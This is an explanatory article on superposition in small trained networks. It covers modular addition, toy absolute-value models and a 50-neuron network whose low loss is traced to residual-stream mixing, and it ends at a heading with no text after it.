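# Forcing superposition in small algorithmic networks by narrowing them or giving them many tasks

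## Why small networks look readable, and what happens when neurons run out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of its most complete work concerns very small networks trained on exact tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime. In several such cases, researchers have recovered the whole algorithm from the weights. They have not managed this for large language models, and one suspected reason is that a large model seems to handle far more distinct properties of its input than it has neurons, so single neurons take part in many unrelated jobs. A small network with one task and hundreds of neurons has no such shortage of neurons. Researchers have therefore begun to create one on purpose, by shrinking the network or giving it many tasks, to see whether they can still work out the algorithm.

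### A network small enough to check by hand

The simplest network of this kind has one hidden layer. Each neuron in the layer multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The number of neurons in the layer is its width. A final linear map, the readout, computes each output as a weighted sum of the neurons' values.

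Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and a layer of width 2:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = A − 2B

With one input on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. With both on, A is 2 and B is 1, and the output is 0. The network computes whether exactly one input is on, which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can do. Neuron B computes the logical AND, since it is positive only when both inputs are on.

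The features of a task are the input variables and computed quantities that the network has to handle. Here they are x₁, x₂, their AND and the final answer. Features are harder to define in a language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

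Sparsity is how rarely a feature is active, and p is the probability that it is non-zero on a given input. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has p = 0.01, their AND is active on average once in ten thousand inputs.

### Modular addition, the standard clean case

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (attention heads that move information between input positions, followed by 512 ReLU neurons) to output a + b modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and began to answer the unseen ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. They found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle, storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113, for just five values of k. The attention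 heads and neurons combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) using the angle-addition identities. The readout then gives every candidate answer c a score built from cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over the five frequencies. All five waves peak together at the correct c and largely cancel elsewhere. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

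Researchers are still revising the details of this picture. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that first-layer neurons were best fitted by simpler trigonometric functions than the ones Nanda and colleagues had used. Both accounts describe the neurons as periodic, but they give different formulas for each one.

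Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, gave a small network the numbers 0 to 66 already placed on a circle. It learned addition modulo 67 perfectly with five neurons and 20 trained parameters. At five neurons per frequency, a network using five frequencies would need about 25. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons, including 44 in the group for one frequency.

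One conjecture is that these networks are readable because they have more neurons than they need. Training can then give each frequency its own group of neurons, so no neuron has to handle two. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, a task with only 11 frequencies. Each neuron settled on one frequency, but its contribution to the scores contained two unwanted waves besides the useful one, and those waves shifted with the neuron's phase (the point in the cycle where its wave starts). In a large group, the phases spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves nearly cancel and the useful ones add up. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. They write that large width is not required for training to succeed but "significantly aids in interpreting"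 the result. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) adds theoretical support with an explicit formula for weights that solve the task, which becomes more accurate as the layer widens.

The evidence for the conjecture is weaker than it seems, though. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network of only 24 neurons from scratch on addition modulo 67, and it stayed readable, with four frequencies and the same pattern of evenly spaced phases as the five-neuron solution. At five neurons per frequency, four frequencies need 20 neurons, so even that network had enough.

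A rival explanation is that the features of modular addition are not sparse. The value of cos(w(a+b)) is non-zero on every input, so p is 1. Sharing a neuron between two quantities that are always active causes interference at any width, and training may keep the frequencies apart for that reason rather than because neurons are plentiful. Nanda and colleagues noted that their task needs a single circuit, whereas larger models run many. A proper test of the conjecture needs both scarce neurons and features that are rarely active.

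### Storing two features in one number

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. A layer of m neurons can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Interference is the unwanted effect that one active feature then has on another's output.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and the hidden layer is a single unit with no ReLU of its own. It stores

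h = f₁ − f₂

The outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only f₁ is on, h is 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If only f₂ is on, h is −1. That −1 would be interference if it were read directly as an estimate of f₁, but the ReLU on the first output cuts it to 0, and the second output is correctly 1. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both outputs are 0, as if neither feature were present.

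That failure happens with probability p² and adds one unit of squared error on each feature, for an expected error of 2p². Storing f₁ faithfully and always answering 0 for f₂ instead gives an expected error of p. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.02 compared with 0.1, and at p = 0.01 it gives 0.0002 compared with 0.01. Interference becomes tolerable because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

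The output ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that the best purely linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however small p becomes. So a researcher who uses a linear test to look for a feature in a layer can get a poor score even though the feature is there.

Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs like the one above. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

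### Computing with shared neurons

In that example, the shared unit only stores values that already exist, and each output is cleaned up separately afterwards. Computation in superposition requires the layer to compute more non-linear functions of its sparse inputs than it has neurons, so the non-linear neurons themselves are shared.

Neuron B from the first example shows the added difficulty. Suppose the task is to report two ANDs, x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, and a single neuron must serve both:

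C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)

One active input correctly leaves C at zero. But when x₁ and x₂ are on, C is 1, and a readout that depends on C alone cannot distinguish this pair from any other that makes C 1. C is also 1 when x₁ and x₃ are on, although neither AND is true. Activating the inputs less often does not help, because the true ANDs and the false positives both need two active inputs and become rare at the same rate.

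Spreading each feature over several neurons reduces interference. The set of neurons that a feature switches on is called its codeword. If every codeword has six neurons and two codewords share only one, the average activation of one feature's six neurons is 1 when that feature is active and 1/6 when only the other feature is. The remaining interference is small enough to ignore or to remove with a threshold.

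Most early work on superposition studied how networks store features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) observes that previous models either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. The main trained example of such computation was a small network for absolute values in Elhage and colleagues' paper. A network may have enough neurons to store its features but too few to compute them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves bounds on both requirements for certain families of AND tasks. As long as few features are active at once, storing the results takes a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number, but a network of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to compute any task in the family needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of that number.

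### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons, but several other causes produce them even when a network has enough neurons, so a polysemantic neuron doesn't by itself show that a network has too few.

One reason a neuron can respond to several features is that the features' directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a two-neuron layer, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back gives each neuron a single feature again. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers where the architecture makes the neuron axes special, for instance by applying a ReLU to each neuron separately, from layers where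 no axis is special, such as a transformer's residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output). In the second kind, there is no reason to expect one feature per coordinate. Even a ReLU only encourages alignment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that a network can still represent features as combinations of neurons, and that training can spread one feature over several neurons.

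A neuron can also come to represent more than one feature by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights leave some neurons slightly tuned to two features at once, and regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) or noise can then make that overlap permanent. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the mathematical result that a constant fraction of features end up sharing a neuron this way, even when neurons outnumber features.

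Counting mixed neurons is therefore a poor way to tell whether a network had too few neurons to give each feature its own. Overlapping feature directions are stronger evidence if a specified readout still recovers more features than the layer has dimensions. For computation, the equivalent test is whether the network computes more non-linear functions, each with reasonable accuracy, than it has neurons.

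### Two ways to apply pressure

An experimenter can try to force superposition by narrowing the network or by adding subtasks at the same width. With narrowing, the experimenter often already knows the wider network's algorithm and can look for traces of it in the narrow one. But as modular addition illustrates, the parts of a single algorithm may all be active on every input, in which case sharing neurons brings little gain. Adding subtasks lets the experimenter set p directly, by making each subtask relevant to only a few inputs.

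Adding tasks does not by itself force features to share neurons. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned several modular-arithmetic tasks using a shared body and a separate output head for each task. After training, the heads were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the solutions occupied only 4 to 8 main directions in weight space. The paper calls this superposition in parameter space, which differs from several features sharing a neuron.

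When a network has more features to represent than neurons, it may learn the naive solution, which gives some features a neuron each and ignores the rest. This network is perfectly readable, but its features don't share neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the choice between dropping and sharing features as a problem of allocating limited capacity. In its simplified model, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, the most important features get whole dimensions, the least important get none, and under suitable conditions those in between share dimensions.

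Training may instead find a regular code, in which every feature has a codeword and the codewords overlap only slightly. Errors are then spread fairly evenly across features, whereas the naive solution computes some features almost perfectly and fails completely on the others. Average loss can hide this difference, so experimenters have to report the error for each feature.

A third possibility is that the network takes a shortcut, lowering its loss by exploiting some accident of the set-up without ever sharing neurons in the intended way. Researchers suspected this of a 50-neuron model trained to compute 100 functions. They therefore use the neutral name "compressed computation" for any set-up that requires a layer to compute more non-linear functions than it has neurons, whatever solution training finds. Finally, the network may collapse, with accuracy near chance, or it may keep working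 by a mechanism that nobody can describe.

### What counts as readable

For these experiments, a mechanism is readable if a short description of the weights predicts the network's behaviour, the description still holds under interventions, and a network rebuilt by hand from it reaches a similar loss. The modular-addition network studied by Nanda and colleagues passes this test with a description made up of five frequencies and ten directions in the readout, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that lies along those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. They also replaced the network's output scores with a sum of five cosine waves, fitting only the five coefficients, and the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

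Even here, the explanation doesn't cover every neuron. Replacing individual neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but the test covered just the 433 well-behaved neurons and left the other 79 unchanged.

Interventions are necessary because a layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear map can read every pairwise AND of the inputs from a suitable layer of random, untrained weights, so finding a feature does not show that the network computes with it. Rebuilding the network from an explanation guards against a different error, in which the explanation fits the weights examined but leaves out an essential part of the computation. How close the rebuilt network's loss must be to the original's is a matter of judgement, but a close match is possible even when features share neurons. Shi and colleagues report that three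 numbers describe the weights of one network with overlapping codewords well enough to bring the loss within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's.

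## Computing absolute values with too few neurons

Research on trained networks that compute with shared neurons goes back to an experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of 100 sparse numbers using a hidden layer of 40 neurons, although an exact solution needs 200.

### Why copying was not enough

They had first tried an easier task, in which a network copies ten features through five ReLU neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron carried a single feature. When each was active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept a neuron each, and the next three shared the remaining two neurons in a kind of binary code. When each was active 4% of the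 time or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

Copying doesn't require a non-linear hidden layer. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Without biases, a network with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many of them. Training worked around the hidden ReLUs in both cases, so the experiment was still about storage.

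No linear map turns both −0.7 and 0.7 into 0.7, so the network has to use its ReLUs to compute an absolute value.

### The task and its clean solution

Each input feature xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between −1 and 1. The target for output i is |xᵢ|. The network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where x is the list of inputs, h the hidden neurons and y′ the outputs. Training chooses the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ separately, along with the output biases b. The hidden neurons have no biases. There are two rounds of ReLU, one in the hidden layer and one on the outputs, and the second turns out to matter as much as the first.

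The loss is the squared error weighted by importance:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(|xᵢ| − y′ᵢ)², summed over the training inputs

A feature with a large Iᵢ costs more to get wrong.

With enough neurons, there is an obvious way to do this:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. One neuron per feature is not enough, because a neuron that receives only x and has no bias responds on just one side of zero. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three features and six neurons, it learned this solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so before plotting the neurons, they rescaled each one to make its largest incoming weight 1 or −1.

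For the crowded version they used 100 features and 40 neurons, partly so that the weights would fit in a readable plot. Importance fell by a fifth from each feature to the next (Iᵢ = 0.8ⁱ). The naive solution gives two neurons to each of the 20 most important features and ignores the other 80. Those 80 together carry only about 1.2% of the total importance, so sharing neurons can improve the weighted loss only slightly compared with handling the top 20 well.

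### From dedicated to mixed neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained this network at seven levels of sparsity and judged how mixed each neuron was by looking at plots of the weights.

| p | Average number of active features | Neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | each serves one feature |
| 0.3 | 30 | each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | a few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | a small number are highly polysemantic and serve features of low importance |
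| 0.01 | 1 | more are polysemantic, alongside many dedicated ones |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | the polysemantic ones serve still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | all are highly polysemantic |

When inputs are dense, each of the 40 neurons handles one feature, so the network covers at most 40 features and leaves out the least important ones. As inputs become sparser, a few neurons start to handle several less important features each, while the most important features keep their dedicated neurons. The dedicated neurons disappear only at the sparsest setting.

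The timing makes sense given how often features coincide. At p = 0.1, a neuron that serves 20 features receives two or more at once on about 61% of inputs, while one that serves two features receives both on 1%. At p = 0.001, about 95% of nonempty inputs have exactly one active feature, so a shared neuron rarely receives two at once.

The sparsest network may not compute all 100 absolute values. The sixtieth feature is only about two millionths as important as the first, so errors on it barely affect the training loss. Elhage and colleagues show which features have weights into each neuron, but not how accurate each output is. They say that training finds solutions that "usefully approximate the computation" with mixed neurons. It is unclear how many features this covers, and any claim of superposition depends on that number.

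The training losses can't settle it either. Changing p changes the task, so a lower loss at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.1 may only mean that the inputs are easier. Elhage and colleagues point this out, and they give no figure for how much extra computation sharing provides. Comparing the loss with that of the 20-feature naive solution at the same p would have avoided the problem.

### One neuron with two unequal jobs

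To see how the sharing works, they traced the weights of a network with only a little sharing. Most of its neurons computed one side of one absolute value in the usual way, but a few followed a different pattern, which the paper calls asymmetric superposition.

Suppose one neuron has to supply the positive side of |x₁| and the negative side of |x₂|. The even-handed way to share it is

S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

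with S added to both outputs. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, S is 1 and both outputs are 1, although the second should be 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the same thing happens with the roles reversed. Each feature interferes with the other at full strength.

Training found unequal weights instead. In the example that Elhage and colleagues give, the neuron is

A = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and it contributes ½A to the first output and 2A to the second. Now x₁ = 1 alone makes A equal to 2, which sends the correct 1 to the first output and an unwanted 4 to the second. With x₂ = −1 alone, A is ½, which sends the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. The interference has become much worse in one direction and much milder in the other.

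If the incoming weights are r and −1/r and the outgoing weights are 1/r and r, each feature still reaches its own output at the right strength. The interference is r² in one direction and 1/r² in the other, so the product of the two is always 1. Even sharing is the case r = 1, and the example above has r = 2. Unequal weights can't remove the interference, but they can concentrate nearly all of it on a single output, where another neuron can deal with it.

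That other neuron inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. A simple version is

B = ReLU(x₁)

with an outgoing weight of −5 to the second output. (The −5 is illustrative. It has only to outweigh the unwanted 4.) The two outputs are then

y′₁ = ReLU(½A)
y′₂ = ReLU(2A − 5B)

Two further neurons, ReLU(−x₁) and ReLU(x₂), supply the remaining sides of the absolute values. They are off for the three inputs below.

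| Input | A | B | First output (target) | Second output before its ReLU | Second output (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 (1) | −1 | 0 (0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | ½ | 0 | ¼ (0) | 1 | 1 (1) |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 2½ | 1 | 1¼ (1) | 0 | 0 (1) |

In the first row, the inhibition overshoots and leaves −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct 0. The second row is right except for the leftover ¼. In the third row, both features are active and the trick fails, because the inhibition meant to cancel the interference also cancels the signal from x₂.

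The failure is sometimes only partial. For positive x₁ and negative x₂, the second output is |x₂| − x₁, or zero if that is negative, so a small x₁ causes only a small error. With x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −1, the second output is 0.9 instead of 1. An inhibiting weight of exactly −4 would correct the second output in the third row, though not the extra ¼ in the first, and it wouldn't help when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. In that case, x₂ lowers A, which subtracts from the second output exactly what the neuron for positive x₂ adds, so the result is again 0 instead of 1. Two given features are seldom active together when inputs are sparse, so these mistakes add little to the network's average error.

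### Why the output ReLU matters

Elhage and colleagues explain the preference for negative interference by splitting the expected loss according to how many features are active. When features are rare, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. Every other output should then be zero. Positive interference in those outputs adds to the loss, but negative interference of any size doesn't, because the output ReLU sets it to zero. Inhibition therefore doesn't have to be exact, and in the example any outgoing weight of −4 or more negative gives the right answer when only x₁ is active.

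This tolerance is also what lets the pattern save neurons. As described so far, it saves none: A and B together supply two sides of two absolute values, which two dedicated neurons could do without any interference. The pattern pays only if the inhibiting neuron has another job as well. Suppose it mainly serves a third feature:

B = ReLU(x₃ + 0.1x₁)

with an outgoing weight of 1 to the third output and −50 to the second. When x₁ = 1 alone, B is 0.1. That is enough to send −5 to the second output and cancel the interference, and it leaks only 0.1 into the third. When x₃ = 1 alone, the third output is correctly 1, while the second receives −50 and its ReLU turns this into 0. Two neurons now supply three sides with small errors. Without the output ReLU, that −50 would be a disastrous error.

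A later experiment without an output ReLU gave a different result. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a layer to compute more functions than it had neurons and read the outputs with a linear map. Under squared error, the network learned the naive solution, which computes half the functions and leaves out the rest. This fits the idea that the output ReLU makes sharing neurons worthwhile, but the comparison isn't controlled, since their target function was different and all their features were equally important.

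### How much of the network the pattern explains

In the network that Elhage and colleagues traced, the asymmetric pattern appears twice, with two neurons each time. Together with the ordinary absolute-value neurons, it accounts for most of the weights. The paper suggests that the few remaining weights act as "small conditional biases", which would mean slight corrections that apply only on some inputs, but it doesn't work out what they do.

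A person can follow this mechanism from input to output, but the evidence for it falls short of the standard met by the best modular-addition work. Elhage and colleagues do not report removing the inhibiting neurons to see whether the predicted interference appears, or rebuilding the network from their description and measuring its loss. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the mechanism as established only in the inspected network. That network was also one of the easier cases. For the sparsest networks, in which every neuron is highly polysemantic, Elhage and colleagues plot the weights but do not explain how those weights produce the outputs.

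Labeling neurons by what activates them most can mislead even in the easy case. After rescaling, the incoming weights of neuron A are 1 and −¼, so x₁ can drive it four times as hard as x₂. Its strongest activations all come from inputs where x₁ is active, so it looks like a neuron for x₁. But it also supplies the whole negative side of |x₂|, because a large outgoing weight makes up for the weak response. Elhage and colleagues found many neurons of this kind, with one primary feature and one or more secondary ones. They noted that these neurons resemble language-model neurons that seem to have a clear meaning at high activation but respond to a mixture of things at lower levels.

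### A shortage of storage or a shortage of neurons

Forty neurons are too few to compute 100 absolute values separately, and also too few to hold 100 independent numbers. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, argues that this set-up mixes two difficulties. A network may have to work with features that are already packed into overlapping directions, or it may have too few non-linear neurons for the functions it must compute. If the hidden layer is smaller than the input, both apply at once, and it is hard to tell from the experiment which caused the sharing. Newgas also describes the computation in these early set-ups as "largely trivial". An absolute value depends on only one input, so the network never has to combine features.

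The copying experiment supports the first part of this objection. That network had nothing non-linear to compute, and its neurons still went from dedicated to mixed as the features became sparser. The same progression in the absolute-value network is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of neurons for computing was responsible. The traced pattern is better evidence, because neuron A's ReLU selects the positive side of one feature and the negative side of another, so the computations for both features depend on the same non-linearity. But the network contains only two examples of this pattern.

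In a follow-up, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had already separated the number of neurons from the number of input dimensions. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 input numbers by a fixed random projection and set the number of ReLU neurons independently, so the input had fewer dimensions than features however many neurons the layer had. In their version of the absolute-value task, networks with more single-feature neurons reached a lower loss. Training could therefore settle on neurons that mixed features even though a more accurate solution with more single-feature neurons existed. Starting the neurons with negative biases was enough to reach the single-feature solutions on a simpler task of recovering the features, but the absolute-value task also needed either a high learning rate or weaker weight decay (a penalty that shrinks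 parameters during training). Jermyn and colleagues worked out the mechanism only for the simpler task.

Newgas gave every input and output its own coordinate, so that only the neurons were scarce. He used pairwise ANDs, which are so numerous that a layer can be wider than its input and still have far fewer neurons than functions to compute. Absolute values would allow a similar test. With 100 features, a layer of 150 neurons has a dimension for each feature but can't give each one its own pair of neurons, so the need to store the features would not by itself explain any sharing of neurons.

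Researchers disagree on whether the 2022 network counts as a trained example of computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues list it as one, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that no trained toy models of the phenomenon existed "until very recently". Later experiments dropped the steeply falling importances, so a network could no longer do well by handling only the few most important features. In an early one, a 50-neuron model seemed to compute 100 functions, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) disputed that interpretation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

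## Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons: the first result and what produced it

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the 50-neuron network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. All 100 features counted equally in the 50-neuron network's loss, and the layers around the neurons had many more dimensions than there were features, so only neurons were scarce. The network's error was still lower than 50 neurons should allow.

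### The network and its naive solution

Each of the 100 inputs is non-zero with probability p = 0.01, so on average one input is active. Non-zero inputs take a uniformly random value between −1 and 1. The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), which is 2xᵢ for positive inputs and xᵢ for negative ones.

A fixed embedding gives each input its own random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. The network multiplies each vector by the value of its input and sums the results to form the residual stream. The 50 neurons read from this stream and add their output to it. Output i is the dot product of the resulting stream with the vector for input i. Training changes only the weights into and out of the neurons.

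The residual connection carries xᵢ past the neurons to the output, so in the intended reading the neurons only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ). Fifty of them can do this perfectly for 50 features. The naive solution does exactly that and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, the expected squared error is

½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Half the features have a loss of 1/6 and the other half have zero loss, so the average is 1/12, or 0.0833. Loss here is the mean squared error divided by p, which makes losses at different sparsities comparable.

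The trained network reached about 0.06. When Braun and colleagues switched on each input by itself, all 100 produced roughly the same response, so the network did not favour any features. For the input they show in detail, a value of 1 gave an output of about 1.6 instead of 2. The residual connection supplies about 1 of that, so the neurons contributed about 0.6 instead of 1. As the input rose from 0 to 1, the output followed the right shape but stayed too low. Braun and colleagues attributed this to the squared-error loss, because larger outgoing weights would bring the active output closer to its target but increase the overall loss.

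Braun and colleagues also measured how much each neuron contributed to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads a feature by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. Several neurons contributed to each function, and the same neurons served several functions. This looked like computation in superposition, but they avoided that name because they suspected the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should. Their experiments to test this were inconclusive.

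Later work was less cautious. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) said the loss was low because the network used several neurons "polysemantically" for each function. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the network as a test case with 100 known mechanisms, one for each input.

### An unintended term in the target

In an analysis first posted in 2025, Bhagat and colleagues traced the low loss to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the dot product of two of them is still typically about 0.03 in size (1/√1000), and it can be positive or negative. The residual connection therefore carries a little of every active input into the other 99 outputs before the neurons do anything.

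Let G be the 100 × 100 table of dot products between the feature directions, and let N(x) be what the neurons add to the outputs. The network's output is Gx + N(x). Subtracting it from the target gives the error:

x + ReLU(x) − Gx − N(x) = [ReLU(x) + Mx] − N(x), where M = I − G

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Training the full network is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons, with no embedding and no residual connection, to output

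y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The mixing matrix M adds a small multiple of every other input to each target. Its diagonal is zero because each direction has length 1. The 100 directions are linearly independent, so the neurons can read and write any combination of features that a plain layer could, and the 1,000 dimensions can be ignored.

Braun and colleagues had looked for this kind of leak. With one input active, they found that most of the unwanted values on the other outputs came from the neurons, not from the embedding. But they compared only the sizes of these contributions, and a small leak can still determine what the neurons learn.

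### Why mixing rewards a shared neuron

Two features and one neuron are enough to show the effect. Suppose the two directions have a dot product of −0.2, which is larger than usual but easier to follow. The neuron then has these targets:

t₁ = ReLU(x₁) + 0.2x₂
t₂ = ReLU(x₂) + 0.2x₁

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the residual connection delivers 1 to the first output and −0.2 to the second. The full targets are 2 and 0, so the neuron has to supply 1 and 0.2.

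A dedicated neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and has outgoing weights of 1 and 0.2. A shared neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 0.6 to both outputs. The table gives the squared error, summed over the two outputs, when one feature is active.

| Active input | Needed from the neuron | Dedicated neuron: output | Error | Shared neuron: output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.2 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.32 |
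| x₂ = 1 | 0.2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.04 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.32 |
| x₁ = −1 | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0, 0 | 0.04 |
| x₂ = −1 | −0.2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0, 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 1.12 | | 0.72 |

Sharing gives a clearly lower total. Without mixing, the best shared outgoing weight is 0.5, and both totals are 1. For a positive mixing entry m, the dedicated neuron's total is 1 + 3m² and the shared neuron's is 1 − 2m + 3m², so sharing's advantage of 2m comes entirely from the mixing. A shared neuron always leaks one feature into the other's output, and M makes part of that leak correct.

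If m is negative, the leak has the wrong sign and the dedicated neuron does better. But in a network with 100 features, each feature has positive entries with about half the others, which leaves many favourable combinations for training to use.

A reader commented on the online version of the work that correcting for the imperfect embedding surprisingly makes the task easier. Bhagat and colleagues agreed, but said this happens only because the leak consists of the inputs themselves. Random noise unrelated to x would add an error that no arrangement of neurons could reduce.

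### What 50 neurons can achieve on clean labels

The tie at m = 0 also occurs with more than two features. Every output of 50 neurons is a weighted sum of the neurons' 50 outgoing weight vectors, so all the outputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. If one unit vector represents each correct output, the squared distances from these 100 vectors to any such subspace add up to at least 50. The naive solution reaches this minimum with 50 squared distances of 0 and 50 of 1, and a network that treats all features alike reaches it with 100 squared distances of ½.

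When one feature is active at a time and M is zero, a layer of 50 neurons therefore cannot bring the loss below 0.0833. Allowing several active features lowers this limit only to 0.0833 − p/32, a reduction of 0.4% at p = 0.01. No choice of weights can reach a loss of 0.06 on clean labels, so the original network's advantage must have come from M.

### Removing and resizing the mixing

Bhagat and colleagues reached the same conclusion by experiment. They first checked that a plain layer trained on ReLU(x) + Mx behaves like the original network, with a loss below the naive level for sparse inputs. The mixing matrix M did not have to come from an embedding, since a matrix of independent random numbers gave a similar curve and a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same losses as the embedding.

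When they set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. Mixing might still have been needed only to help training find a good solution that would also work without it. To test this, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean labels. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

Given the limit on clean labels, neither test could have produced a loss well below 0.0833. The tests show that the low loss depends on mixing, but a network that shared its neurons evenly could also have a loss close to the naive loss. Only the errors on individual features can distinguish such a network from the naive solution.

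Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded from these errors that the solution under squared error is naive. They measured the errors at p = 0.02 over ten random starts, without a residual connection. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean, compared with 1 for an exact naive solution. The ratio was again 0.999 when they kept the random embedding but still left out the residual connection. So the embedding alone does not produce sharing, because the inputs also have to pass through it to the outputs.

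*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) adds evidence from larger layers, with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features as neurons. After training with squared error, neither the network's own readout nor a separately fitted linear readout could reliably identify the active features.

Bhagat and colleagues also varied the size of M by drawing its entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and training networks at values of σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then rose. The two-feature example behaves similarly. Sharing lowers the loss in proportion to m, but the part of the mixing that the neuron cannot reproduce adds an amount proportional to m². The total loss, 1 − 2m + 3m², falls until m reaches ⅓ and then rises.

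The best σ is close to the spread of M's entries in the original network, which is also about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, since Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. However, Braun and colleagues write that they chose this size because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, whereas small embeddings caused more interference and worse performance. They may therefore have unknowingly selected a favourable amount of mixing. With 100 dimensions, the entries of M would have a spread of about 0.1, above the largest σ in the sweep.

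### What the neurons learn from M

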